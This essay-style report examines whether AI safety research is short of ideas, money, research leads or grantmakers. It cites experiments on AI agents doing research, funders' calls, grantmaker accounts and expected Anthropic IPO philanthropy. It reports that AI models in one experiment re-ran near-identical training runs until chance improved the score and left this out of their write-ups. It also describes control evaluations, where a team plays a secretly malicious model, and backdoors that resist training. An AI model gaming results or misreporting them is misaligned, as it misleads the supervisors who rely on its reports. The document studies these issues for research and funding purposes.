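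Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Authors from the original teams graded the results as conference submissions. One question, from a team including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to specialised chips. The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

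Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never started again from scratch. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unspent.

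The AI agents had managed almost all the engineering without help, so they lacked something closer to research taste than to imagination or technical skill. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. When they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

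Epoch AI ran a different test, in which AI had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Neither model had seen the human method, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Once the testers allowed for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out.

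Newer models also failed to match the human paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. Fable 5 failed too, even when the testers gave it the text. Owen and Bye concluded that AI still has trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. Employers may therefore be too quick to assume that AI will soon run the experiments and people will only need to choose the questions. Misleading write-ups also create work for supervisors. A lead who replaces four juniors with AI agents still has to check the agents' reports, and the lead's time was already the scarce resource.

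AI does far better when somebody has stated a problem exactly and a computer can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 project, a language model proposed programs and a computer scored them, which led to improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. In 2026, a team at Prime Intellect had AI agents search for better ways to train a small language model. The team scored the results on training speed and model quality, and the agents beat its human baseline.

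Some safety problems can take a similar form. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and others in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. The agents beat human researchers in a limited comparison, but people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score it, which is much of what a research lead does.

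None of these experiments asked an AI to propose a safety agenda. Epoch AI came a little closer by testing models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The tasks also included graphic design, so the overall results don't show much about how well models plan research.

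AI can speed up research a great deal without choosing its direction. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Capabilities researchers can measure progress by a model's scores. Safety researchers often lack such a measure, and Christiano thought the field's highest-level questions would depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research sooner than it helps with the safety questions that most need a research lead.

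Much then depends on whether people can recognise a good research idea when an AI produces one. Yudkowsky thought funders could not do this even for human researchers. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues offer weak support for Christiano. They never accepted a bad paper in the agents' own review process, but they had no good paper to judge, so they might have rejected a good one too.

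Nobody knows how soon AI will overcome these weaknesses. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, possibly less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. If the extrapolation holds, a junior hired today would probably not become a lead in time to matter, and donors would do better to fund managers and computing power for existing leads. If recursive self-improvement is a decade or more away, today's juniors could spend years leading their own teams.

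## Whether good research directions already exist but lack money and staff

AI safety is not short of research directions if it already has more worthwhile questions than people or money to pursue them. Funders are well placed to judge this because they see which proposals arrive and which ones they reject. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, listed 21 areas of technical safety research and invited researchers to apply for money to work on them.

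### The 2025 call for technical research

The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research institute. A first application needed only 300 words. The call was partly meant to measure demand for funding, so the foundation encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

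Many of the areas were defined well enough for a researcher to start at once. One was "control evaluations", which test whether developers could safely use an AI model that was secretly working against them. One team designs monitoring and restrictions, and a second team plays the malicious model and tries to do harm before the first team stops it. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy suggested measuring how well human auditors would work as a safeguard. It also suggested testing how far an earlier finding about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, depended on the details of the experiment. Researchers had found that training a model to resist attacks failed to remove its backdoors and sometimes made them worse. A junior researcher could work on this question without first settling what it would take to align a superintelligence.

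Shortly before the call, Peter Favaloro, who was building the foundation's new technical grantmaking team, wrote that for a year or two its spending had been limited mainly by the number of staff able to find, judge and help start projects. The foundation had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. But when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

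Both sides can cite this. Favaloro's first point shows a shortage of reviewers, while the second suggests that extra reviewers would not have found many good projects waiting for them. However, a project is ready to fund only when it has a question, a plan and somebody capable of leading it, so Favaloro would also have seen few good projects if the field had plenty of good questions but no free research leads. His second point is more credible than his first, because he was about to recruit grantmakers and so had a reason to stress the shortage of reviewers but not the shortage of projects.

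Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, then reported that the foundation's technical team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025, including grants outside the call. The team had tripled in size, and Mendel thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If good directions had been running out, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse. Mendel was advertising jobs on the team and judging its own grants, many of which had not yet produced results. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that more money adds nothing.

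The British government's AI Security Institute also received many applications, more than 800 from 466 institutions, for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and announced a first group of 60 grantees. Companies, governments and charities had together provided £27 million. The institute had an interest in presenting its programme as popular, and most of the applications did not reach the shortlist. But its reviewers still found at least 60 projects they considered worth funding, which is some evidence that the field has promising directions.

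Some good projects may have lacked money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued this in December 2024 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*. More than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, which had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including some right-leaning think tanks. Organisations doing that work had to compete for a much smaller pool of money. Todd had seen this while recommending grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he was partly making the case for groups he had assessed. His argument shows that certain organisations were short of money, but few of them were research groups with a new technical agenda.

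A 2021 reply to Charlie Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* gives a clearer example of research short of money. A researcher in a university safety lab wrote that the lab had no research engineers and no large cluster of chips, and that some of its safety projects had been waiting for more than a year because it had nobody reliable to carry them out. The researcher stood to gain from more funding, but an old backlog of specific projects is still good evidence that this lab was not short of research questions.

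### Whether the available directions avoid the hard problems

A long list of research directions is weak evidence against a shortage if none of them leads to a solution. Open Philanthropy said that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. It set a particularly high bar for three areas, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", and advised undecided applicants to choose something else. Someone who thinks AI safety is short of ideas would expect the shortage to be worst in these two areas.

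John Wentworth had made the general complaint in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem*. He compared most of the field to a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that researchers who try the hard problems get nowhere, move to easier ones and then find reasons to think the easier ones matter. In his account, their visible progress attracts newcomers and money, so the field grows without getting closer to a solution. Wentworth works on the kind of theory he thinks the field neglects, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

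Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, partly agreed with him. It wrote in its call that many techniques for making early advanced AI safe would probably fail once AI could outsmart the people overseeing it. It expected the remaining obstacles to require fundamental research rather than straightforward engineering. On this view, existing directions are much more likely to be too few or too weak for superintelligence than for AI systems near human level.

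Researchers who work on current models can reply that near-human systems are dangerous too, and will arrive first. Open Philanthropy thought that AI might be able to do most of what knowledge workers do within a few years, and that producing misaligned behaviour in the laboratory would help developers catch it when it arose naturally. Wentworth's account of researchers' motives does not refute this argument, because a problem chosen for being easy may still be useful to solve. The disagreement depends on whether methods that work on near-human AI would help people align later systems.

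One critic who replied to Mendel's post thought that Coefficient could fund work on the hard parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers did not understand those parts well enough to recognise good proposals. The critic estimated that a single grantmaker with that understanding might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money, and had sent Coefficient a list of about ten candidates, many of whom wanted to make grants while still doing some research. If this is right, the field already has some ambitious directions but lacks reviewers who can tell which are good. The critic shares Wentworth's view of which problems are hard, so a reader who rejects that view has little reason to accept the critic's argument.

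The interpretability researcher Dan Braun raised the same issue in a May 2026 post wishing that the typical safety researcher were "much more ambitious". Braun blamed job and funding incentives, and praised people who had taken risks on ideas that did not work out. In the discussion that followed, Braun named ambitious directions such as deep learning theory, agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) and Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI. All of them had some funding, but Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work. Braun also agreed that narrow research has high value, especially for newcomers, and that grantmakers struggle to judge proposals without short-term milestones.

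Braun's examples suggest that the field has ambitious directions but gives people weak incentives to pursue them. Better pay might attract more researchers, but it would not help funders choose between them. Both participants had a stake in the question. Braun counts some interpretability research as ambitious, and Redwood is known for control evaluations, one of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

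### Paying for many explorations at once

If funders cannot tell which ambitious idea is right, they could pay for many. A commenter on Steiner's 2021 post called this approach "embarrassingly parallel", a computing term for a job that splits into parts needing no coordination. The commenter suggested listing every academic literature that might help with AI safety and giving each to a different researcher to master. The researchers would then enter a tournament in which one player makes a proposal, another tries to find flaws in it, and a judge picks the winner. The best players would advance until only the strongest proposals and the objections hardest to answer were left.

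A prize would let a donor pay for ideas without first finding a research lead. Wentworth worries that large sums would make people compete to look good to funders, and that worry applies to prizes too. Another participant thought scarce money makes this worse because it leads to more rejections, and each rejected applicant becomes a little more cynical and tries a little harder to guess what the funder wants. That is plausible for small grants, but a very large prize could attract people who had no prior interest in the subject.

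The tournament also needs judges, and the field disagrees about what good work looks like. One commenter wanted to fund almost any honest applicant, on the assumption that people would forget the mediocre results. Another replied that alignment research has no reliable measure of quality apart from forum votes and the opinions of well-known researchers, so mediocre work might not be forgotten. An independent researcher said that funding for a year or two was fairly easy to get, but few people could count on it for ten, and a newcomer might need a year of study before contributing anything. A donor who wants unusual ideas would therefore have to make longer commitments to people with no track record.

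These arguments are about how the scheme would work, and nobody in the thread had results from it. The Alignment Project resembles the scheme's first stage because it pays dozens of teams to try different approaches. However, its reviewers were much more selective than some of the commenters wanted.

### Grantmakers and founders in 2026

Funders had much more money to give by 2026 than in 2017, when donors spent about $9 million on AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Several funders told 80,000 Hours they worried about finding enough people to manage the money, much of which might take years to spend. 80,000 Hours disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder and the author's former employer.

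Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, a low-confidence figure that he said took him 20 minutes to produce. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million. While working on AI governance at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals that his team rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. He could imagine money or ideas becoming the bottleneck one day, but thought the field was "far from that world". Hazell had just left Coefficient for another funder and wanted more people to become grantmakers, but his account is still direct evidence of a shortage of reviewers, at least in governance.

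Luke Muehlhauser made a similar appeal in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The commenter said five established organisations, including METR and MATS, could each use another $10 million, and asked why a funder with idle money did not give it to them.

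Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons. Some organisations wanted to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other funders was scarcer. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient might also have funded a group recently, or not yet had time to look at it again. These reasons weaken the claim that a shortage of reviewers is the only constraint, because an organisation that needs a second funder is short of money, and one whose extra projects fall below the standard may be short of good ideas. The size of the reviewer shortage also depends on how much checking a funder insists on, since the commenter's preferred method would distribute the money with far less staff time.

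Grantmakers also do some of the work of research leads. Mendel spent most of his time seeking better proposals, for instance by suggesting agendas to promising researchers. When Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment, Mendel encouraged him to consider a larger project. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal eventually received $1 million and founded a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. A colleague wrote that Mendel's knowledge of interpretability and theory had led to proposals in those areas that would not otherwise have existed. Coefficient wanted grantmakers who could succeed as researchers, but found that most such people preferred to stay in research. The shortage of grantmakers that Hazell describes therefore partly overlaps with the shortage of people who can choose research directions, and hiring administrators would not fix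 it.

Other projects have a clear purpose but nobody to run them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2025), said that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. By May 2026 he had a list of dozens of projects he wanted somebody to start, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, and Coefficient had closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time looking for founders. These are mostly governance and public-interest projects. The funder had already supplied the ideas, so the absence of these projects shows a shortage of founders.

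Coefficient Giving has since publicly appealed for such people. On its *Project Tailwind* website, it calls for ambitious AI safety initiatives to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". People can know that a problem is unsolved without having a promising way to attack it. A founder who takes on an open research problem may therefore need a new idea, whereas setting up a company scorecard is mostly a matter of executing a plan.

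Some organisers of training programmes argue that good technical and policy ideas now outnumber the people able to carry them out. They want more generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters and founders. By their count, more than 20 research fellowships were training thousands of people, while about seven programmes would train around 300 for other work. Employers told them that a research vacancy could attract dozens of qualified applicants and a non-research vacancy five at most. The organisers were advertising a residency for generalists, and they gave no list of neglected ideas to check. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, written from a donor's perspective, partly supports their case because it describes much of the field as limited more by a lack of good founders or good researchers than by money. But since it includes researchers, the field may also be short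 of research leads.

### Money from the Anthropic listing

Much more money may be on its way. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, described three sources of charitable money, all of which depend on the share price:

| Source | Approximate value | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving the money away |
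| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | Not legally binding; founders cannot sell some shares for up to 365 days |

Anthropic described the founders' pledges in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Both waiting periods could end early, depending on when Anthropic publishes its results, and some of the founders' shares may become available after about 180 days. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no minimum annual payout, so working charities could wait much longer for the money.

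Most of this money has no assigned cause, and AI safety will have to compete for it. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for global poverty and animal welfare preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff. At least one founder planned to give to a savings programme for American children. Some of Anthropic's other recent commitments went to San Francisco Bay Area charities and to research on AI's effects on jobs. Even a small share would be a large sum for AI safety. As an illustration, suppose donors gave it a tenth of the fund's and employees' money over ten years. Canelakes valued those two sources at about $144 billion in total at the share price of $87.64, so AI safety would receive $1.44 billion a year. At $30 million per grantmaker, the lower end of Muehlhauser's estimate, spending it would take 48 more grantmakers, about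 as many as Hazell thought the whole field had in March.
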